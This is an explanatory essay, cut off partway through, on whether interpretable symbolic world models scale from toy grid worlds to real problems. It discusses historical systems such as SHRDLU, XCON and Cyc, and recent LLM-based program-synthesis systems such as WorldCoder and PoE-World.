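# Do interpretable symbolic prediction systems that work on toy problems scale to the real world?

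## What is an interpretable symbolic prediction system, and what makes a problem a toy?

An interpretable symbolic prediction system forecasts what happens next using rules, equations or program code that a person can read. Many such systems do very well on small artificial problems, such as a maze of a few dozen cells. Researchers disagree about whether the approach can do as well at predicting weather, traffic, disease or human behaviour, where many of the leading predictors are large neural networks that nobody can understand by reading them.

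A prediction is a statement about something not yet observed, worked out from something observed, such as where a car will be in one second or whether a patient will survive pneumonia. A world model is a predictor that takes the current state of an environment and an action, and returns the next state. The state, action and next state make up one transition. *Agent2World* (2025) writes the transition function as T: S × A → S, where S is the set of possible states and A is the set of possible actions. When chance plays a part, the model has to return a probability for each possible next state, p(s′ | s, a). Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) aim to learn a model of this form in *One Life to Learn*.

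A symbolic model consists of rules, equations or program code. An opaque model is one that a person cannot follow by reading it, such as a large neural network, which consists of a huge array of learned numbers. A symbolic model can also become opaque in practice if it grows large enough.

Symbolic models take three main forms. A rule list is a series of conditions checked in order. For example, it might predict high risk if a patient is over 65 and breathing fast; otherwise, high risk if blood pressure is low; and otherwise, low risk. An equation relates quantities. For example, d = 4.9t² gives the distance in metres that a dropped stone has fallen after t seconds, ignoring air resistance. A program can combine rules and equations, and add memory and exceptions. To predict the queue at a traffic light, it might add the cars that arrived in the last minute to the previous count and then,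 if the light was green, subtract up to twenty without going below zero. People can write such programs by hand or use program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits given examples.

### A world model in ten lines

A grid world is a small artificial environment of cells and objects with a few fixed rules. A standard example is the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, on grids from 5×5 to 16×16. In the simpler version here, the agent (A) moves north, south, east or west, picks up the key (K) by stepping on it, and opens the door (D) with a "use" action. A wall (#) divides the grid, and the goal (G) is in the far corner.

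```
      1  2  3  4  5
  1   K  .  #  .  .
  2   .  .  #  .  .
  3   .  A  D  .  .
  4   .  .  #  .  .
  5   .  .  #  .  G
```

The map never changes, so three facts describe the state: the agent's cell, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. These are the transition rules:

```
next_state(agent, has_key, door_open, action):
 1  if agent is at GOAL: return state unchanged
 2  if action is "use":
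 3      if has_key and agent is beside DOOR: door_open = yes
 4      return state
 5  target = the cell one step from agent in the direction of action
 6  if target is WALL or off the grid: return state unchanged
 7  if target is DOOR and door_open is no: return state unchanged
 8  agent = target
 9  if target is KEY: has_key = yes
10  return state
```

Suppose the agent stands at column 2, row 3, as drawn, already has the key, and faces a locked door, and the action is "use". Line 1 does not apply because the agent is not at the goal, but line 2 does. Both conditions in line 3 hold, so line 4 returns a result in which the agent is in the same cell, still has the key, and the door is open. If the action had been "east", the target would have been the door cell, so line 7 would have applied and the agent would have stayed where it was.

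A reader can check the whole model as well as a single step. If the agent starts in the left room without the key, it can reach only 40 states: 9 before it has the key, 10 with the key and the door still locked, and 21 once the door is open. With five actions in each state, there are 200 cases, few enough to check in an afternoon. The reader can also answer some questions about all the cases without going through them one by one. For example, the agent cannot reach the goal without the key, because the door is the only gap in the wall, only line 3 opens the door, and line 3 requires the key.

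Some of the 200 cases matter much more than others. In two of them the agent picks up the key, and in only one it opens the door. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points to the same imbalance in the standard door-and-key world, where the opening action has an effect in a single state. A model without line 3 would predict 199 of the 200 cases correctly, but no plan made with it would get the agent through the door. A person reading the code would notice the missing line at once, though it would be hard to detect from the model's 99.5% score.

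Machine-written programs can be checked in the same way. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) includes a program for a key-and-door game, written by the large language model (the kind of network behind chatbots) in the system TheoryCoder-2. The program is about a page long and has mistakes. The code for "forward" checks only for walls and closed or locked doors, so it predicts that the agent will walk onto a key in its path, which the game forbids. The code for "drop" puts the key in the cell ahead even if that cell is a wall. Many test runs could miss these mistakes if the agent never tried to walk onto a key or drop one into a wall.

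### What makes the problem a toy

A toy problem is small and clean enough that someone knows the right answer or can easily check it. The key-and-door world has five features that make it a toy, and traffic and disease have none of them.

A toy problem has few states. Twenty cars on a stretch of road, each in one of a hundred positions, can be arranged in 10⁴⁰ ways, even ignoring speed and the fact that real positions are continuous. That is too many to check one by one. Still, the number of states is probably the least serious of the five differences. On a 100×100 grid with one wall, one key and one door, the agent can reach nearly 20,000 states, and the same ten lines predict all of them correctly. A symbolic model gets longer when it has to cover more variety, meaning new kinds of object and new exceptions.

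The designer also supplies the object vocabulary, which is the list of objects and properties the model uses to describe its world. In the Farama Foundation's grid world, the agent receives each tile as three numbers for object type, colour and state, where a door's state is 0 if open, 1 if closed and 2 if locked. The agent therefore doesn't have to identify doors from a picture. Khan and colleagues observe that earlier work on symbolic world models generally assumed a ready-made description of this kind, which is easy to obtain only in simple environments. Even in simple environments, the choice of vocabulary matters. Ahmed and colleagues' system wrote faulty tests for whether a door was open when they encoded doors under names such as "open_door" and "closed_door", but it consistently wrote correct tests when they made the door one object with "closed" and "locked" as properties.

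On a road, a system can apply the wrong symbol to a person in its path. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the street. The car's sensors detected her about six seconds before impact, and the software labelled her first an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, as Fortune (2018) reported from the federal investigators' preliminary findings. According to the later official report, quoted by Streetsblog USA (2019), the system never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Whatever form the rest of the software took, even a perfect rule about pedestrians is useless while the person in the road is labelled as something else. The match between a symbol and the thing it stands for is called grounding, and in a toy problem that match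 is already made.

In the grid world, the same action in the same state always has the same result. But a driver at a yellow light may or may not brake, and two patients with the same chart may have different outcomes. The best available model for such cases gives probabilities, which are harder to check because one surprising outcome doesn't refute them. A checker needs many similar cases and has to decide what counts as similar.

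Full observation means that the agent sees everything that matters for the next step. In the "dark" variants of *KeyRoom* from MiniHack, another collection of small game worlds, the agent lacks this because it can see the key only from an adjacent cell. Outside games, a truck can hide a car, and an infection can be under way before symptoms appear. Hidden facts can also make predictable outcomes look random. If the model has no record of whether the door is locked, the action "east" will seem to work only some of the time, and a learner may settle for a probability even though an exact rule exists.

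The last feature of a toy problem, a known right answer, may be the hardest to do without. The grid world's designer wrote its rules, so anyone can compare the learned rules with the true ones. No such rules are available for pneumonia. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. According to Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, the model scored 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The problem could not be detected from that score.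 Because the model was readable and editable, its makers could find the asthma effect and remove it, but they relied on medical knowledge to recognize that it was wrong.

Textbooks sort environments by much the same features and add a few, such as whether the world keeps changing while the agent deliberates and whether other agents matter. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a university lecture course, remarks that the real world combines all the unpleasant ones. A designer of toy problems can introduce them one at a time to find out which one breaks a method, which isn't possible in real traffic. For example, the Farama Foundation's *MiniGrid Documentation* lists add-ons called "Stochastic Action" and "Fully Obs".

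### What "interpretable" can mean

Discussions of interpretability usually start with Lipton's essay. Lipton criticizes researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent.

Simulatability is the strictest. It requires that a person be able to work through every calculation from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time. The ten-line program and a short formula both meet this requirement. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counting the correct answers. Lipton notes that size can mean either the length of the whole model or the amount of work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with thousands of branches may need only a dozen yes-or-no questions for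 any one patient, so a reader can follow each prediction without having read the whole tree.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement that each input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive explanation, even if nobody can keep the whole system in mind. Line 7 of the program means "locked doors block movement" whether the program has ten lines or ten thousand. An input label such as has_key must also mean what the reader thinks it means. Reading one part in isolation can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

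Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. We can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but nobody can prove this for modern deep learning.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems wrong under Lipton's definitions. The program in Ahmed and colleagues' appendix is short enough to run by hand, but an opaque language model generated it. Conversely, a linear model with ten thousand unnamed inputs has a well-understood training procedure, but no one can read the result. For prediction systems, the finished model matters more than its origin. Readability, meaning how well a person can predict, explain or correct a model's behaviour by reading it, depends on simulatability and decomposability.

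A symbolic system isn't necessarily interpretable. Lipton argues that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### What it would mean to scale

A claim that a symbolic method scales may be about predictive accuracy, search effort or readability. Accuracy is how well the model still predicts in a larger and messier world. It is usually measured by held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on cases not used to build the model. Search effort is the computation, data and language-model calls needed to find the model. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

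In the grid world, a table of all 200 cases, one per row, could replace the ten-line program. The table predicts perfectly and takes little work to compile, and each row is easy to understand. On the 100×100 grid, the same kind of table still predicts perfectly, but it has nearly 100,000 rows and no one will read it. The ten-line program stays short on any size of grid, but somebody has to find it, and if each line could be any of just twenty statements, there would be about ten trillion candidate programs.

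Published experiments also show that systems that solve the same problem can need very different amounts of computation. Ahmed and colleagues recorded the share of game levels solved, the computing time and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the language model processed. Every system they tried solved a simple maze called Labyrinth. Asking a language model directly for the moves took 5,173 tokens, compared with 21,378 for TheoryCoder-2 and 56,360 for WorldCoder, an earlier program-learning system. On a harder level that required both fetching keys and unlocking doors, TheoryCoder-2 needed 1,961 tokens, compared with 40,960 for the direct method, because it could reuse rules it had learned before. Learning those rules in two practice levels had taken about 42,000 tokens, so whether TheoryCoder-2 uses fewer tokens overall depends on how many later levels reuse them.

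A symbolic system can look very accurate because people have already found the rules for it. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) joins a neural network that recognises objects in an image to hand-written transition rules, and compares this hybrid with a purely neural world model in a world of buttons, doors and lava. The neural model recognised the objects in a single image just as well, but its forecasts got worse the further ahead it looked. Small errors compound, so a model that is right 99% of the time at each step, with independent errors that never cancel, is right about 67% of the time after forty steps. Exact rules do not drift in this way. When the researchers changed the door so that it alternately opened and closed, they only had to replace the rules. The hybrid then solved 94.9% of the test levels without retraining,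 against 7.2% for the neural model.

That is good evidence that correct rules are valuable. But Andreoni and colleagues assumed complete knowledge of the rules, full observation and no randomness, and they list all three as limitations. Their system did not have to search for rules, and the part that processes the image is itself an opaque model.

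## What happened when earlier symbolic systems left their toy worlds?

Researchers have been trying to take symbolic systems out of toy worlds since about 1970, mostly without success. The best-known systems used hand-written rules, so their record is only partly relevant to models learned from data. Some weren't strictly predictors, since they held conversations or configured computers, but all of them depended on an accurate symbolic description of their world.

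### The blocks world

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, conversed in typed English about a simulated table top with coloured blocks and pyramids on it. According to the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), a survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, it obeyed commands to stack blocks, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about the present and past states of the table. It had no physical arm, so it moved a block by changing its own record of where the block was.

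Winograd gave his program the kinds of object, the effect of each move, and a complete and correct list of what was where. The complete list helped it resolve ambiguous commands. For example, "put the pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that a pyramid now on a block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go on top of a block already in the box. If the list shows no pyramid on a block, the program can drop the first reading. Lighthill points out that the table-top world was small enough for classical theorem-proving to settle ambiguities in this way. Nobody has a complete list of the objects in a street, so an object's absence from a list is only weak evidence that it isn't there.

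According to *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988), MIT researchers hoped to make their "micro-worlds" gradually more realistic and then combine them. Winograd was one of the first to give up on this plan, and went on to teach Heidegger in a computer science course.

### Two arguments that micro-worlds would not grow

Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, blamed AI's disappointments largely on the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine the items in a knowledge base grows far faster than the knowledge base itself. If a conclusion takes five steps and a program can use any stored fact at each step, the program has 10¹⁰ possible chains to try with 100 facts and 10²⁰ with 10,000 facts.

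Programs avoid most of these chains by using heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look. Lighthill replied that people had supplied the heuristics. Chess programs had reached the level of a county club player by using a scoring function built entirely from human knowledge of the game. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, worked because its makers had put in a lot of detailed chemistry. General methods had run into a combinatorial explosion, and only methods specific to one domain had worked. SHRDLU already needed a large computer to converse slowly about a table top, and Lighthill expected the explosion to defeat any attempt to extend it to a much wider world.

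John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that AI researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion and used heuristics to reduce it. The need for detailed knowledge didn't trouble him either, because he thought finding ways to represent knowledge was the main unsolved problem. Lighthill had praised automatic aircraft landing as a success for conventional engineering, but engineers had made that task more like a toy problem. McCarthy noted that it relied on radio signals giving the plane's exact position and on a straight runway guaranteed to be clear, and he contrasted this with landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it.

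McCarthy's side turned out to be right about chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with fast search and a scoring function that relied heavily on human expertise. Chess has exact rules and no hidden pieces, so the victory shows only that people can manage the combinatorial explosion when they already know the rules. Computers also learned to recognise handwriting, which Lighthill had called completely out of reach, but mainly with opaque models trained on examples.

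Dreyfus and Dreyfus had a deeper objection, which was that everyday life can't be divided into parts to be studied separately and later combined. Physicists can study simple systems this way because the parts obey the same laws when they are separate. But the worlds of business and theatre, Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued, are elaborations of one common-sense world and make sense only to someone who already understands it. For example, a program might know how people are seated, order and pay in a restaurant. If a customer runs out without paying because the kitchen is on fire, the program also needs knowledge that isn't about restaurants to make sense of this, such as knowledge of fire, fear and what people owe each other in an emergency.

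The example supports the claim that a micro-world leaves out background that a system will need outside it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also suggested that this background might not consist of facts and rules at all. A child who plays with liquids for years may learn to recognise typical cases without any underlying theory. That was hard to test in 1988, but researchers in Texas were already trying to write the background down.

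### XCON, a system that worked

XCON, originally called R1, did succeed in commercial use. Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers with so many options that most orders were one of a kind, and someone had to make sure the parts would work together. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program that took a customer's order for a VAX-11/780 computer, worked out any changes needed to make the machine work, and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. Digital's manufacturing organisation was already using it regularly.

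R1 had 772 rules in 1980. On average, three others could follow any given rule, so ten blind choices would allow about 59,000 sequences. R1 mostly avoided searching through them because its rules were specific enough that at each step, in McDermott's words, "it simply recognizes what to do". In the essay *Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu cites a figure of 40 million dollars a year for Digital's savings from R1.

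XCON took a lot of work to keep up to date. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that after seven years the program had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

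I think XCON worked outside the laboratory largely because its problem kept several features of a toy.

Digital's own engineers had designed the components, so there was a right answer that someone could look up. The order form named every part, so the system's symbols were already grounded. But Digital kept releasing new products, so the rules kept changing, unlike those of a grid world.

### Cyc

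Two earlier programs led Douglas Lenat to Cyc. Both tried to make discoveries by symbolic search. His Automated Mathematician, from the 1970s, started with 115 concepts and about 250 heuristics, and made new concepts by modifying old ones. It got as far as prime numbers, then stopped producing interesting concepts. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also invent new heuristics. It designed the fleets he used to win a space-battle tournament in 1981 and 1982, though he removed its bad ideas every morning and gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. EURISKO eventually stopped producing interesting results too. Lenat concluded that a program could not keep learning unless it already had a huge stock of common sense.

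In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to have people type in common-sense knowledge. His team began with encyclopedia articles but soon decided to encode what the articles leave out because every reader knows it. An early test was to understand two sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." That takes knowledge of death, war and time, and of why someone might mourn an enemy. Cyc's mistakes showed how much the team had left out. It once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it had melted, because the bronze would still be bronze and the team hadn't entered the fact that statues need their shape.

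Lenat predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading, and would later run its own experiments. Around 1991 he expected this learning to begin at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995. In 2001 he predicted 100 million assertions by 2007. By Liu's account, Cyc reached about 30 million assertions after 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work, and never began to learn on its own. Liu estimates that the cost of an assertion fell from about five dollars before 2010 to 70 cents after 2015. That is a real improvement, but thirty years of ordinary practice might produce as much, and the later assertions may have been easier. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked every new axiom by hand.

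Cyc also ran into the combinatorial explosion Lighthill had described. Its most general reasoning program was so slow that the whole system ran faster without it, and the staff switched it off in 2010. They relied instead on more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules. When Cyc ran out of time on a problem, they often asked a human expert for a shortcut and added it to the system.

Cyc had paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc's work with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to show its reasoning for each patient it named. Lenat said that 95% of the assertions used for such queries were in Cyc before the project began. If so, its general knowledge carried over to a specialised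 job. Former employees were less sure, and one suspected that some clients would have done better with simpler software built for their own problem.

In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, a Google engineer who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with techniques for reasoning at scale, representing context and organising hierarchies, and says that these have touched most people's lives. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that an AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world. Neither claim is a measurement of how well Cyc reasoned. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Cyc clearly missed its founder's targets, but there is no held-out accuracy figure for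 comparing it with other systems.

### Which explanation fits?

The usual explanation for why these systems struggled outside their toy worlds is that people had to enter the knowledge by hand. This fits XCON's upkeep very well, but it fits Cyc less well, because Lenat found the money and staff, and Cyc reached three times his 1991 threshold. Perhaps the true threshold is far higher, but anyone who argues this needs a way to estimate it.

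Brittleness, meaning sudden failure on cases the rule-writers did not foresee, is more a symptom than a cause. The melted statue mistake was easy to correct, but each correction covers only one gap, and nobody can list the gaps in advance. Rapid growth in the number of possibilities to search was a serious problem for general theorem-provers and Cyc, but XCON largely avoided it by staying within one domain.

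Inability to learn from data is probably the main reason these systems failed to scale. Translation allows a nearly direct comparison. The software company ABBYY spent over $80 million on a system that translated through a universal symbolic representation of meaning. According to Liu, the company recognised in the early 2010s that it could not compete with Google's statistical translation, which learned from existing texts. Cyc had the same problem. A 2006 attempt to translate English sentences into its logical language was correct only about half the time, so Cyc couldn't take in text that might have added to its knowledge.

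### A bad way to learn, or a bad thing to learn?

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, accepts that symbolic methods have failed but argues only that they are a bad way to learn, because it is hard to search the space of symbolic structures for the right one. The right model could still be symbolic, since a learner could work in some other way and still output rules or code.

The ten-line grid-world program shows why the search is hard. Without the line that opens the door, it scores 199 out of 200. Suppose a learner adds that line in two stages. If it first adds "the door opens when the agent has the key", the score falls to 191, because the program now predicts that the door will open when the agent is elsewhere in the room. If it first adds "the door opens when the agent is beside it", the program trades one error for another and the score stays at 199. Only the complete rule scores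 200, so a learner that keeps only improvements will never build it in stages. A neural network's numbers, by contrast, can change by tiny amounts, and training can usually compute which direction reduces the error. Lenat had run into the same difficulty with symbolic rules. Small changes to his mathematical concepts often gave useful new ones, but small changes to his heuristics almost always gave useless ones.

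Ruthenis has not yet built the learner the proposal needs, and leaves open how it would work. Apart from a wider argument about how far the world can be compressed, the main evidence that such a learner is possible is that people can break their own understanding into parts and reason about them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus would deny that this is true of common sense. Ruthenis concedes that intuition may be the only way to access some of it, but expects the rest to be symbolic enough. Cyc doesn't settle the question, because it tested whether people could write down their background knowledge, and a computer might find rules that people use but can't state.

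A learned symbolic model would not need people to type in its rules, which Lenat's team once estimated took 80 minutes each. But learning would not automatically supply the object vocabulary or connect it to the world. If the model is a large collection of logical statements, the search for conclusions can still grow explosively, as it did in Cyc. A program that computes the next state directly needs no search to run forward one step, although finding the program does require search. If the world changes as quickly as Digital's product range did, the learner will have to keep relearning the model.

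Early failure is also weaker evidence against an approach than it looks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote that the neural networks of their day did well on very simple problems and deteriorated rapidly on harder ones. This was a fair description of those networks, but it would have been badly wrong as a forecast for neural networks in general. Neural networks recovered because researchers found training methods that kept improving the results as data and computing power grew. Lenat's programs never had a learning method like that, and the case for modern program synthesis depends on whether it has one.

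## How do systems learn a world as a program, and how far beyond grid worlds have they got?

Large language models have made program synthesis much more practical. A language model has learned from huge amounts of code and text about how things work, so it can write a plausible transition program from a few examples. It can often repair the program when shown where a prediction went wrong. Systems that use language models this way have moved from grid worlds to parts of a few Atari games and to puzzle games that come without instructions. Most still depend on people or other software to turn the picture on the screen into a list of objects.

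### Write, run, repair

Several of these systems build on WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, tested on grid worlds and simulated household tasks. It works in a loop:

1. The agent takes a few actions and records each transition, along with any reward.
2. A language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) reads a sample of the transitions and writes two Python functions. One predicts the next state. The other predicts the reward and whether the agent has reached the goal.
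3. The computer runs both functions on every recorded transition and compares the predictions with what happened.
4. Each mismatch goes back to the language model as a counterexample, together with the faulty program, and the language model writes a new version. This continues until the program fits the whole record.
5. A planner, which is an ordinary search algorithm, tries out sequences of actions inside the program until one of them reaches the goal. The agent carries out the plan, and any result that the program failed to predict becomes a new counterexample.

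Suppose the program for the key-and-door world has no rule for opening the door. The agent, holding the key and standing beside the door, chooses "use" and the door opens. Step 3 detects the mismatch, and the language model can add the whole rule in one edit because its training text describes keys and doors.

But the record can't contain such a transition until the agent has opened the door. WorldCoder therefore also requires that the program let the planner reach the goal, a requirement Tang and colleagues call optimism. A program in which the door never opens fits the early data perfectly but leaves the planner with no route, so the language model has to propose a way to open the door. The agent tries it, and if it fails, the failure supplies a new counterexample. Without the optimism requirement, the agent never earned any reward on the household tasks.

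They also proved that if the world is deterministic, the planner is perfect and the true program is among the candidates, the agent reaches the goal within D × (K + 1) actions. D is the number of steps in the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which, for each transition, some candidate program fits all the others but gets that one wrong. Every failed plan takes at most D actions and yields a counterexample that the earlier ones did not already cover, and there can be at most K of these. With D = 20 and K = 9, for example, the agent needs at most 200 actions. The theorem does not limit the computation needed to find each new program.

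WorldCoder learned the rules of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, from about 50 actions, while neural networks that learned by trial and error needed over a million steps to solve levels with two boxes. Learning used about 400,000 tokens, which cost roughly $15, and after that the system could play without calling the language model again.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training data almost certainly covered Sokoban, and they made two checks. When they prompted the language model to reason about each move and play directly, it solved only 15% of basic levels, so prior exposure to the game was not enough to play it well. They also added a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned that rule too. The second check is more convincing, because few Sokoban guides would mention blocked teleporters.

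WorldCoder's largest programs were a little over 250 lines long and covered household tasks such as heating food and putting it away. It assumed a deterministic world and received each state as a list of named objects with their positions and properties.

### Why one large program is hard to find

Suppose a program is 20 tokens long and each token could be any of 10. There are 10²⁰ candidates, and a computer that tested a million a second would need about three million years to check them all. If the program consists of four independent pieces of five tokens, each piece has only 10⁵ candidates. The same computer could check all 4 × 10⁵ in less than half a second.

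The saving depends on being able to test each piece by itself, which would not work for the two conditions for opening the door.

Language models do much better than these numbers because they don't guess blindly, but length is still a problem. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, it gets a 20-token program right about 82% of the time and a 2,000-token program right about once in 500 million attempts. If the long program can be split into 20 pieces of 100 tokens that can be tested separately, the model gets each piece right about 37% of the time, and should need about 55 attempts in total to get them all. This calculation is simplified, because many different texts can express the same rule, errors are not independent, and repairing a program is easier than starting again. But it shows why researchers have tried to break world models into parts.

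### Hundreds of small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write hundreds of small programs, each describing one kind of change to one kind of object. For example, one program sets the player's vertical speed to −6 (upwards) if the player presses "fire" while touching a platform. Some conditions in Atari games, such as how long the player has been falling, aren't visible in the current frame, so the programs can also use the game's history.

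Small programs can contradict each other. The system, also called PoE-World (for "product of programmatic experts"), combines them with this formula:

p(outcome) ∝ p₁(outcome)^θ₁ × p₂(outcome)^θ₂ × …

Here pᵢ is the probability that program i assigns to an outcome, and θᵢ is that program's weight. The ∝ means the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Ordinary code returns a single answer, so PoE-World puts most of the probability on that answer and spreads a little over the alternatives. A program whose condition does not hold assigns equal probability to all outcomes.

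For example, suppose the player can only jump or stay put. The jump rule gives jumping a probability of 0.9, and a cruder rule that players keep still gives it 0.2. If both weights are 1, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for jumping and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for staying, so the combined probability of a jump is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the jump rule's weight is 2 and the cruder rule's is 0.5, that probability rises to 98%. A rule with weight 0 has no effect, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1.

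PoE-World chooses the weights that make the recorded frames most probable, then deletes every program with a weight below 0.01. Since the weights are ordinary numbers, a standard optimiser can adjust them all together, much as in training a neural network. This removes part of the difficulty that Lenat ran into, because a bad rule no longer ruins the whole model and a small change to a weight makes a small change to the predictions. The language model still has to guess the text of each program.

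PoE-World learned two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames, followed by at most 3,000 steps of its own play. In Pong, the final score is the player's points minus the opponent's and runs from −21 to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score stays at zero until the player picks up a key. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a different layout. They compared PoE-World with other methods, including PPO, a standard method for training a neural network by trial and error.

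| Method | Pong | Pong, three balls | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each move | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned far more from a little data than any other method. It still lost badly at Pong, where PPO won comfortably after 20 million steps. With three balls, PPO's lead shrank a lot while PoE-World's score hardly changed, as one would hope from rules about paddles and balls in general. The 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge are for the first key, near the start of a long game. The planner reached it in five of nine tries, and each learned model got three tries for the reported score.

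The program for Montezuma's Revenge ran to over 4,000 lines, which may be too long for anyone to read. WorldCoder's program for the same game had fewer than 100 lines, but it wrongly let the player fly around the map and included bullets, which the game does not have.

On 1,000 frames of random play, PoE-World's longer program predicted the complete next observation correctly only 31% of the time, against 10% for WorldCoder. Part of its success in planning seems to have come from extra rules that exclude impossible scenes. One such rule is that the player's feet must line up with the top of a platform. Without these rules, accuracy was almost the same, at 30%, but the planner reached the key in only two of nine tries. Nine tries are too few to be sure of the difference, though the new layout gave a similar result (four successes with the rules, two without). If the difference is real, the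 extra rules resemble the door-opening line in the grid world, which hardly affected accuracy but which every plan needed.

PoE-World was given its objects by OCAtari, a program that works out their positions from the game's memory, and did not learn them itself. The researchers had to fix OCAtari's mistakes by hand for each game, which they say made it infeasible to test the full set of Atari games. They also wrote the function that decides whether two objects are touching. The result therefore shows that many small programs can describe the motion of known objects in two games, but it is little evidence about the rest of Atari.

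### A world with chance in it

Khan and colleagues applied a similar approach to Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and fights zombies that move partly at random. Their system, OneLife, gets a single run through the game, with no rewards or human-specified goals. A language model plays the game, because a player acting at random would die too soon. The model is instructed to discover as many rules as possible.

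Each rule has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect. If the player steps right while a zombie moves left, OneLife adjusts the weights of the rules about player and zombie movement but not those of the rules about inventory. Together, the rules give a probability for each position the zombie could move to, rather than a single exact prediction. In this way OneLife learned that zombies tend to chase the player.

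OneLife beat its baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios, which covered activities such as collecting, crafting and combat. The baseline used PoE-World's method of fitting weights but OneLife's own explorer and rule writer, so the results compare only the two methods of fitting weights. In each test, the model had to rank the true next state above altered versions that broke the game's rules, for instance by letting the player make a tool without the materials. OneLife ranked the true state first only 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the baseline and 8.5% for guessing.

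OneLife's rules seem to have mattered more than their weights. When the weights were not fitted, the rules still ranked the true state first 13.0% of the time and generated states very slightly closer to the real ones than with fitted weights.

Khan and colleagues also used the model to compare pairs of plans, and it picked the better plan in all three cases they tried. In one case, making a sword before fighting two zombies did 2.0 damage per second in the real game, against 1.0 for fighting immediately. The model predicted 2.03 against 1.67, which is the right order but a much smaller gap. Random guessing would get all three cases right one time in eight, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

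Randomness made the problem harder, but the researchers also made it easier by rebuilding Crafter to give the system a complete list of the world's objects and their properties, often over a hundred entries long.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. Later levels introduce new objects and rules. In one of the easier games, clicking a cell changes its colour and sometimes its neighbour's, and the player wins when every cell matches a pattern that nearby squares encode.

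The score for each completed level is the ratio of the human number of actions to the player's number, squared, up to a cap. A player who takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels, completing only the first three in as many actions as a person earns 6/21 of the total, or 29%.

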